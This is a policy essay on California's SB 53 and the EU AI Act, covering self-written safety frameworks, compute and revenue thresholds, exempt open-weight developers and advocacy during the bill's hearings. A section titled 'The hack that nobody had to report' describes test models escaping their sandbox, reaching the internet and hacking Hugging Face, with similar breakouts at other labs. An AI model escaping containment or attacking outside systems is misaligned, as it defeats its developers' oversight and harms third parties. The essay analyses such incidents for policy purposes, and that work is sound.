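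The list of signatories is a poor guide to which companies are careful. Mistral and xAI both failed the Future of Life Institute's index, yet Mistral signed every chapter and xAI signed the one on catastrophic risk. Meta ranked well above both and signed nothing. A company that signs is promising how it will prove that it obeys the law, and that promise is easy to make before anyone has checked the proof.

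Refusing to sign has disadvantages, though. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected them to also face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta has the same legal duties as Google but has to convince the Commission in its own way that it meets them. Outsiders will have trouble judging whether Meta's approach is as demanding, because the Act does not require companies to publish the evidence they give the regulator.

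### Promises a company writes for itself

SB 53 sets the same rules for every large frontier developer, but its strongest rule requires each company to follow a framework that the company wrote itself. Of the two invented developers, Birch could comply by following an undemanding framework, even while Alder tested far more.

More troublingly, the duty to comply may fall hardest on the company that promises most. Suppose that Alder's framework contains 30 promises that an outsider could check and Birch's contains three, and that each promise has an independent 2 per cent chance of being broken each year, through a missed deadline or a skipped test. Alder then has a 45 per cent chance of at least one breach in a year (1 − 0.98³⁰), while Birch has a 6 per cent chance (1 − 0.98³). Alder is nearly eight times as likely to break the law, even though it does far more for safety.

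The good-faith exception would not help Alder. It covers misleading statements, and the section has no equivalent for a company that honestly tried to follow its framework and failed.

How much this matters depends on the consequences of a breach. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. On the numbers above, Alder can expect 0.6 breaches a year, so if the state caught every breach and imposed the maximum each time, Alder would pay about $600,000 a year on average and Birch about $60,000. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the difference is roughly a tenth of one per cent of revenue, which is a weak reason to rewrite a safety policy. Company lawyers may worry more about bad publicity, or about plaintiffs in other lawsuits citing the breach. Those effects are harder to estimate, and they would probably be larger for a company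 whose reputation depends on being careful.

Developers' actual frameworks show how much the wording matters, and they are easiest to compare on what stops a release. xAI's first framework, since replaced, set a numerical limit on how often a model could lie, and a week later the company released a coding model that exceeded it. If a large frontier developer did the same today with a model big enough for the act to cover, the state would have a fairly simple case against it.

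Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in April 2026, instead gives the company the right to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Nobody outside Anthropic could show that it had broken that clause, whatever it released. xAI's test is undemanding, since a model could lie almost half the time and pass, but an outsider could prove that xAI had broken its rule. Precision exposes a company to the law, so a company with a lax but precise rule can be more exposed than one that tests extensively but has a vague rule.

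The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before the release of any model with what it called High capability. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change publicly and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If a law makes such a framework binding, the exception becomes part of the law's requirements. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards in response to a careless competitor and still comply, even though the law's supporters hoped it would protect careful companies from such competitors.

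### Did the law reward a weaker promise?

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, soon after SB 53 did, and is the most prominent case that might show developers becoming vaguer under the act.

The old policy worked by if-then rules. Anthropic defined capabilities that would make a model more dangerous, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and matched each to safeguards. If a model reached a capability before the safeguards were ready, the company had promised to hold the model back, and to pause training if necessary. The new policy replaced most of these rules with regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, on which Anthropic publicly grades its own progress. It also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would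 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This looks like the pattern that people worried about vagueness predicted. A company that misses a goal hasn't breached a rule, and a test that depends on a "significant lead" needs someone to decide who is ahead and by how much.

But nothing public ties the change to the law. Besides competition and slow governments, Anthropic said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made the thresholds less useful for persuading others that the danger had arrived. It did not mention legal exposure. A company would be unlikely to admit to such a motive, so the omission proves little, but there are better grounds for doubting the connection.

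SB 53's duty to comply applies most directly to Anthropic's separate compliance framework, so dropping a promise from the Responsible Scaling Policy would have reduced the company's legal risk only slightly. Competitors were also giving developers a reason to loosen their promises before the governor signed the act. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals dates from April 2025, five months earlier.

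The ban on misleading statements, however, covers anything a frontier developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk, which would include a voluntary policy. If Anthropic's leaders had privately come to doubt that they would ever pause alone, the ban would have given them a legal reason to stop promising it. The law would then be working as intended, since the public is better off knowing that a pledge no longer holds. The separate compliance framework is also a better example of the worry about vagueness than the February rewrite is, because a company that keeps one document for the state and another for its ambitions has a reason to put as little as possible into the first.

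One company's change of policy can't settle whether SB 53 leads developers to make fewer commitments that outsiders can check. Someone would need to collect the frameworks every large developer published before and after the law and count the checkable commitments in each. If the number fell mostly at companies SB 53 covers, the law would be a plausible cause. If it fell just as fast at developers the law doesn't cover, competition or changing evidence would explain more. The count would also have to include companies that began with almost nothing, such as xAI, which replaced its thin first framework the day before SB 53 took effect. The law could make careful developers more guarded while prompting one that was behind on safety reporting to publish its first serious document, and both effects would make the companies' documents more alike.

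### What could stop the race to be vague

The simplest answer from defenders of SB 53 is that the public can read the frameworks. If Alder promises 30 things and Birch promises three, journalists, customers and competitors can compare the two documents, and Birch will look worse. xAI's first framework looked worse in such comparisons even before the law required one. The American Enterprise Institute's report makes the related argument that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

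Outsiders can easily compare the frameworks themselves, but not most of what lies behind them. The summaries of internal risk are confidential. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which from January 2027 will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year. Developers can redact what they publish. An outsider can see that Birch's framework is short, but not whether Birch's tests are good, and so may reasonably treat a long and detailed framework as a better sign than it is.

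The rule about changes has a similar strength and limit. A company has to publish a justification for every material change, which gives critics a dated explanation to quote and check. This prevents quiet retreats, but a company can still retreat openly. Anthropic voluntarily published its reasons for the February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If that policy had been its SB 53 framework, the rewrite would have met the requirement in full, even though it removed the pledge.

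The remaining answer is that the state can set common standards later. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the expert report on which SB 53 drew, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wanted disclosure requirements to be "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers". The act requires disclosure but doesn't set those standards. It does require companies to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, so a future standard would have a place in their frameworks, but a company could describe its approach to a standard without meeting it.

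*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace whose contributors include people now at Anthropic and OpenAI, defends the act as a way of gathering evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. The report says that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be, and it describes the act as a first step that must be followed by others. This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure, but it is less reassuring to a careful developer that expected the law to put its rivals under the same burden now.

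### California's November proposals

California has begun to consider a different approach. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) credited SB 53 with establishing baseline requirements for safe AI. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced "baseline standards for all AI developers" as new.

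Under the November recommendations, the state would set the minimum standards that every company has to meet, which companies now decide for themselves. Newsom's office says the standards would cover training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed independent organisations would turn the standards into test procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

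In the invented example, this would replace Alder's 30 promises and Birch's three with a single list. Alder could still promise more, but it would no longer be the only one at risk for falling short on the basics, and Birch could not comply by promising less. Splitting the work between the state and the testers might also keep the rules from going out of date, because the state could leave a standard fairly general while the testing organisations revised the procedures. But the split gives the testers a lot of power, and two of them could interpret the same standard differently.

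CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several other changes. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. They would have to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency, and state officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to act. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design AI. This disclosure differs from SB 53's ten topics because every company would have to report the same kind of figure, and none could comply with a paragraph of general intentions.

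SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, had already moved part of the way by creating a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models. As a bill, it would also have had a state agency publish an "advanced safety standard" for judging whether a model substantially exceeded the minimum requirements, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That standard would have let Alder show that it did more than the law required, but would have done little about a minimum that Birch had largely written for itself.

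The November proposals need the legislature's approval to become law, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The standards at the centre of the proposals do not exist yet, so nobody can say how demanding they would be or which companies would find them hardest to meet. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert report behind SB 53 before he joined the company, told CalMatters he was encouraged to see progress on independent evaluation. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut models down. Neither mentioned common standards in the remarks CalMatters quoted.

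## Developers and activities the laws do not reach

Even a demanding common standard would bind only the companies the law covers. California sets thresholds for the computing power used to train a model and for the developer's revenue, while the EU relies mainly on computing power. Neither exempts foreign companies, although a duty is much harder to enforce against them than to write into law.

### Compute, revenue and territory

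The text of SB 53 in AGORA defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce it, exceeds 10²⁶. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers) by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past that number, so it can have duties before it finishes the model.

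The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it judges it comparably capable. California's officials have no such discretion. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state's Department of Technology will make annual recommendations instead.

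The heavier duties in SB 53, including the safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Legislators first set the threshold at $100 million to avoid over-burdening small start-ups, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and raised it after opponents objected. The total includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or are under the same control. A parent company with high revenue therefore can't avoid the duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. But because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a laboratory that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

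A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has some lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The attorney general therefore could not fine a smaller developer under the act for concealing an incident, even though doing so would break the law. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger could still sue.

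SB 53 has no clause limiting it to companies based in California. According to the law firm Baker Botts' briefing *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), the state will probably apply the act to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other laws. The EU's AI Act explicitly applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. However, a developer that puts a model's weights online for anyone to download may have no office, staff or bank account in either place.

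### Has any model passed California's line?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model meets the 10²⁶ threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. If that were right, SB 53 would have applied to almost nobody when it took effect. Yet the explainer also says the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Both statements can be true only if all those companies had started far larger runs, because a frontier developer must have trained, or started training, a model above the threshold.

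The evidence contradicts the statement about models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimate would have to be more than four times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the 10²⁶ line, and Epoch marks it as one of its more precise estimates because it could draw on the training time, the hardware and statements from xAI and Elon Musk. Epoch describes Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass the line, seven months before the governor signed SB 53. It estimates that the next version, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Other developers were not far from the line either, because it is only ten times the EU's, and Epoch had identified 33 models above that one.

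In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably cross it soon. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, counted three. SB 53 therefore covered a few models from the start, and Brookings is more accurate about companies than about models.

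The estimates are rough, though. Epoch's table puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below the line, while the other two counts include at least one OpenAI model above it. When a developer publishes too little to calculate the compute directly, Epoch infers it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

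### Eight developers

The table applies the tests to eight developers. The biggest, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, clearly meet the revenue test because each earns far more than $500 million a year. The compute figures are Epoch's estimates for models up to mid-2025, so these companies have probably trained models with more compute since then. The laboratory with little revenue is hypothetical.

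| Developer | Compute (estimated unless marked) | Revenue above $500 million | SB 53's full duties | EU systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10²⁵, low precision | Yes (known) | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10²⁶, speculative | Yes (known) | Yes; it wrote a framework for the act | Yes |
| Google | No figure; Gemini 2.5 Pro probably above 10²⁵ | Yes (known) | Probably | Yes |
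| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10²⁵, preliminary | Yes (known) | Depends on its newer models | Yes |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Grok 3: 4.6 × 10²⁶, high precision | Yes, with affiliates (known) | Yes; it declares compliance | Yes |
| Well-funded laboratory with little revenue | Above 10²⁶ (assumed) | No (assumed) | No; lighter duties, no civil penalties | Only if it offers the model in the EU |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10²⁵, low precision | Makes no difference | No, on this estimate | Yes, on this estimate |
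| DeepSeek | No model on Epoch's list above 10²⁵ | Makes no difference | No, on this estimate | No, on this estimate; basic duties only |

xAI is the clearest case. The American developer with the weakest record on safety reporting was also the first to cross California's compute line, by a wide margin. It now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, whose revenue is many times the limit.

On Epoch's estimates alone, Anthropic would be a marginal case, because the plausible range for Claude Opus 4's training compute, 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, spans California's threshold. Anthropic settled the question by writing a compliance framework. Meta is harder to place. Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training when Epoch made its estimate, would have used about half the threshold, so whether the law covers Meta depends on later models such as Muse Spark.

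A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors and trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, but sold nothing, would have very light duties under SB 53 for the risk it could pose. It would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from using the model internally. Since it released nothing, it would have no transparency report to write. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but most kinds count only if somebody gets hurt. The investors' own revenue would not add to these duties unless one of them controlled the laboratory, which a minority shareholder normally does not. SB 53 therefore does little to address the worry that a company might automate its own research in private.

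Mistral falls between the two thresholds, so on these figures the EU's heavier duties apply to it and California's do not. Epoch's estimates put some Chinese models there too, with Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10²⁵ and ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek appears to be below both thresholds. If it offers a model in the EU under a free and open licence, it needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

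### Why compute is an imperfect guide

The legislature's staff used the word "frontier" differently from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. Epoch estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the bill's threshold, and DeepSeek's models are below the threshold too. The staff were thinking of what the models could do, which is only loosely related to compute.

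One reason is that developers have found ways to improve models with less computing power. Until about September 2024, they typically used 100 times as much computing power on pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, as on the post-training that follows. New reinforcement-learning methods then produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Epoch thinks this is largely why GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding, while probably using less training compute.

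A tenfold cut in pre-training compute can bring a model below the legal threshold. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ for post-training, a total of 3.03 × 10²⁶, or about three times California's threshold. Using the newer methods, it could get an equally good model from 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁴, a total of 3.3 × 10²⁵, or about a third of the threshold. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies with the benchmark. But if Epoch's lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 was below the threshold.

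Developers can also stay under the compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one so that it gains much of the large model's ability. SB 53 counts the compute used for the small model's own training and later fine-tuning, but does not mention the compute that went into the large model. Epoch AI raises the same problem for synthetic training data in general. A company that already has a model above 10²⁶ operations is still a frontier developer, so it avoids only the transparency report for the small model. A rival that distils from another company's model may avoid the frontier developer requirements altogether.

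Reasoning models also improve when they spend more time on each question. That computation happens after training, so it doesn't count towards either threshold.

A large training run can also be a poor sign of a model's ability. Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some people in the field suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods. This mismatch helps laws cover laggards, because a company that makes up for weaker methods with more computing power is more likely to cross a compute threshold.

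Some of these problems may shrink. Developers have been increasing reinforcement learning much faster than pre-training, and its compute counts toward SB 53's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though it expected GPT-5 to be an exception and the next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5. A developer at 3.6 × 10²⁵ that grew fivefold a year would pass 10²⁶ in about eight months, so some of the Chinese companies may already have done so. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated to around 30 notable models above California's threshold by the start of 2027, and Baker Botts cites a projection of more than 200 by the start of 2030.

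### How long an exempt model stays behind

An exemption does little harm if the exempt models are too weak to be dangerous, but they are not far behind the best models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded, based on open models small enough to run on a personal computer, that any frontier capability will probably be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. In August 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the best closed models. OpenAI competes with those models and has an interest in making them sound alarming, but his claim is consistent with Epoch's.

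Suppose Alder, the careful developer in the earlier example, finds in testing that its new model gives expert help with a pathogen. It spends three months adding safeguards and then releases the model. Nine months after Alder's discovery, an exempt developer reaches the same capability and publishes the weights without safeguards. The law has then given the public nine months to prepare. That delay is useful because it could be long enough to fix vulnerable software or tighten the screening of DNA orders, but nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

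An exempt model may also be easier to misuse than a stronger one. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open weights create a further gap, because other people can alter them. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it "has used, or intends to use", so a firm that downloaded a covered model and removed its safeguards with a small amount of extra training would probably not qualify. That firm would have no duties as a frontier developer even though it had made the model more dangerous, and this could happen after the original developer had complied with every duty.

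### The hack that nobody had to report

The laws also do not reach some conduct at the companies they cover. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported, citing Politico, that the episode triggered no disclosure rule in California. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

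The wording of SB 53 broadly supports that report. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and The Next Web's account mentions no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage.

Deception is the category that arguably applies. The models plainly got around OpenAI's controls, but the act also requires that they did so by deceiving OpenAI. A model that exploits a software flaw to leave its sandbox has evaded its developer but not necessarily deceived it. The case for a duty to report would be much stronger if the models also hid their activity from OpenAI's monitors. Under the act, the developer is the first to judge whether the category applies.

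Because of the injury requirement, a developer would have no duty to tell California that a foreign intelligence service had copied a frontier model's complete weights unless the theft led to someone's death or injury. Legislators narrowed the bill's incident categories to events that actually cause harm, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes they made to satisfy opponents. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in 2025 that the higher bar would reduce the companies' paperwork, but that the loss of information might make it harder for governments to deal with future harms.

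Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major laboratory to seek changes to the act. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not bypass a company's internal controls.

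The request addresses a weakness in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A half-trained model that has used 6 × 10²⁵ may therefore not be one yet, even if its developer already has duties. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, found the company's new enthusiasm for the act "a little funny" but welcomed the proposal. He wrote that policymakers are still new to the idea that a model can be dangerous before release, and that it helps when OpenAI says so.

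OpenAI's definition is narrow, though. It closely fits the Hugging Face hack but would miss some similar incidents. A model that broke out of its sandbox and went no further would not count. Read literally, the definition would also exclude a model that wiped another company's servers without exposing anything confidential. OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session. The change seems not to have passed, because California's expert advisers were still recommending in November that disclosure rules cover loss of control.

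SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Part of a company's military work could therefore fall outside the law, even when the company itself is fully covered.

### Where the gap falls

There is a good case for having thresholds. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) quotes the state's expert report, which warns that thresholds can miss key players but calls training compute perhaps the "most attractive option". A company can estimate its compute before training, but it can't know what a model can do until it has built and tested it. A university group training a model with 10²⁴ operations can be sure, without consulting a lawyer, that the laws don't cover it. Compliance also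 takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If writing and maintaining a framework cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million line and 20 per cent for one that earns $10 million.

Brookings reports a worry that companies will stay just under a threshold to avoid the duties. This seems unlikely to matter much for leading developers while the duties are mainly to publish documents, because the computing power they would give up is worth far more than the paperwork costs. It could matter for a company that can match its rivals with less compute, and it would matter more if the duties became heavier.

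Defenders of SB 53 can also point out that the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* treats the choice of companies to cover as still open. But the act requires the department to keep the definitions focused on models and developers "at the frontier", and Epoch AI points out that a compute threshold has to rise over time to avoid covering a large number of models. If the best models reached 10²⁸ operations and California raised its threshold to match, a developer two years behind could no longer be covered, even with a model more capable than any that SB 53 covered in 2025. The legislature foresaw part of this problem, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may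 require another law.

Of the five companies at the bottom of the Future of Life Institute's index, only xAI clearly has to meet the full duties of California's SB 53. Available estimates put Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek below its compute threshold. The EU's heavier duties apply to Mistral, and to Z.ai if it offers its larger models there. For a critic choosing between Anthropic and xAI, SB 53 does roughly what its supporters hoped, since both companies have the same duties on paper. But it offers almost nothing to a critic whose main fear is a Chinese open model with weak safeguards, and public criticism has little effect on those developers either.

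Unreported incidents are a problem at the top of the index. The three companies that disclosed breakouts in the summer of 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) all rank in its top four. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the most serious breakout, so critics still depend on what the better-ranked companies choose to reveal about such incidents.

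## Whether campaigning for a law means naming companies' failures

Before legislators decide which developers a law should cover, someone has to persuade them that they need one. Testimony from TechNet, a technology trade group, showed why this is difficult when a California State Assembly committee heard SB 53 on 16 July 2025. Its representative, Robert Boykin, said that many companies were already investing heavily in safety practices such as red teaming (adversarial testing). His remarks are in CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

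If Boykin was right, a law would add paperwork and change little. The best reply is that some companies have not done what they promised, but legislators would want to know which ones. A critic who turned to legislation to avoid choosing between Anthropic and xAI would then have to choose in a public hearing.

The objection is right that broken promises are the most direct answer to Boykin. But campaigners have at least three other arguments for a law, and these treat individual companies quite differently.

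### Four arguments for a law

Campaigners can argue from risk without naming any company: advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, so the public needs to know how developers manage the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called a "godfather of AI", made this argument in a press release by Encode AI (2025), a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. He said that the risks "could threaten us all" and that greater transparency about companies' safety work was an important step. The argument would hold even if every developer were conscientious. But opponents can call the evidence too thin to justify a law, and the argument gives no reason to expect that companies would manage the danger badly if left alone.

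Advocates who use the codification argument name companies to praise them. They say developers have already promised to test their models and publish the results, so a law would only hold them to their word. SB 53's sponsors relied heavily on this argument, and the July draft of the bill included a finding that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to safety protocols. The argument reassures legislators who worry about burdening an industry, but it is open to Boykin's reply that companies that already behave well don't need a law.

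Campaigners who argue from broken promises answer that reply by naming laggards, and in the summer of 2025 they had two good examples. Google took months after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, to publish a safety report for it, according to the news article *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports*. xAI released Grok 4 that July with no safety report. Google later ranked in the top three of the Future of Life Institute's index and xAI was near the bottom, so a company that is careful in most other ways can still fail to publish a safety report on time. The argument from broken promises also doesn't apply to a developer that never promised anything, however little it does about safety.

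Campaigners who argue from incidents name whichever company had the accident. Their argument is hard to dismiss because something has already happened, but they have to wait for a disaster or a near miss. They also hear only about accidents that become public, so the company they name may be the one that was most open about its failure.

### What supporters told California's legislators

SB 53 is a useful test because its supporters had both examples of broken promises available. Senator Scott Wiener expanded his bill into a transparency measure the same week Grok 4 came out, and the July hearing took place a week later. The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill again on 11 September, three weeks after xAI belatedly published a model card.

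The table covers the case that Wiener, the sponsors, their witnesses and the committee's staff made in the two hearings, the staff's two written analyses, the press releases that Wiener's office and Encode AI issued on 9 July, and Anthropic's letter of support.

| Developer | Credited with safety promises or practices | Own documents cited as evidence of danger | Faulted by name for a late or missing safety report |
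|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Nobody in this group accused a named developer of breaking a safety promise, or even mentioned xAI, the company with the most obvious recent failure.

The names in the first column come mostly from the codification argument. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had made voluntary commitments, and linked to the Seoul commitments. Encode AI named the same four. The list omitted xAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments and whose conduct best showed why the other signatories' promises might need a law behind them. The list only gave examples, so the omission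 may mean nothing, but it kept the campaign from praising xAI for a promise it was breaking that week.

The sharpest accusation in either hearing did not name a company. In September, Adam Billen of Encode AI told the committee that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had recently written to "a large AI developer" that the industry was not where it needed to be on safety. Billen was probably referring to a letter about harm to young users that Bonta and Delaware's attorney general had sent to OpenAI a few days earlier. According to the CalMatters transcript, Billen used the letter to criticize the whole industry, then turned to the companies' public commitments.

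On the other side of the debate, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that SB 53 should focus on the risk of each model instead of the size of its developer. They cited DeepSeek as a small company whose models could be as risky as those of large developers. They did not criticize DeepSeek's safety practices, but this was the only case in the record of anyone singling out a low-ranked company as a possible danger.

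Legislators also did not ask which company had broken its word or why voluntary promises were not enough. In September the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked how the bill would avoid stifling innovation, what the worst scenario was, and whether "nefarious" people would care about the law. Another member, Joe Patterson, asked how it would apply to companies outside California. In July, Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for Wiener's vetoed SB 1047, urged him to settle his differences with the opposition.

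Dixon came closest when she asked why the large platforms had taken no position on the bill. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. In July he had complained that "industry actors" had helped push a federal ban on state AI laws, and that some people in the industry would oppose even the most minimal rule, but he didn't identify any of them. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1 in September, and Governor Newsom signed it 18 days later. The Office of Governor Newsom (2025) presented the law as a way to build public trust while still spurring innovation.

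Wiener had good reason to be tactful. Newsom had vetoed his previous bill, and Wiener told the committee in July that he needed the administration's support. Google was staying out of the fight, and attacking it by name could have made it an active opponent. By September a Meta spokesman was calling SB 53 a step towards the balanced regulation his company wanted, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Tact can't explain all of that goodwill, because some of it came from the way legislators narrowed the bill.

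SB 53 is one bill, and hearings are only a small part of a campaign. The committee allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, and nobody kept a public record of what supporters told legislators in private. But the bill's supporters avoided naming companies' failures, at least in public, which counts against the objection that doing so is unavoidable.

### Failures in other industries and in the future

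The supporters still needed examples of failure, so they took them from other industries. Billen said that AI seemed to be following the same path as unregulated social media. The committee's staff repeated the governor's expert working group's comparison with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. The staff also argued that earlier independent audits of energy companies could have changed the course of the climate crisis. San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers* also explained the case for the bill through the lessons of social media and tobacco.

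These comparisons let a campaign describe corporate misconduct without accusing an AI company of any. They are also easy to rebut, because tobacco companies hid alarming research, while the AI companies in the staff's own analyses had published theirs. Showing that AI developers might behave the same way would require an example of one withholding information, and the nearest examples were Google and xAI.

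The supporters also warned of failures that had not happened yet. Anthropic's letter said that without SB 53, competition could wear down safety programmes. This applies the argument from broken promises to the future, so it accuses nobody. Wiener made a similar argument about accidents, telling Dixon that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the strong public reaction could squelch innovation. Both predictions are plausible, and Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause, five months after the letter, suggests that the competitive pressure was real. But predictions are weaker evidence than past events, and legislators who doubt them have little to check.

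### The evidence comes from those who publish

SB 53's supporters did name companies when they needed evidence that the models themselves were dangerous. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. Much of the available evidence was in the developers' own safety documents, so supporters had nothing to quote from companies that hadn't published any.

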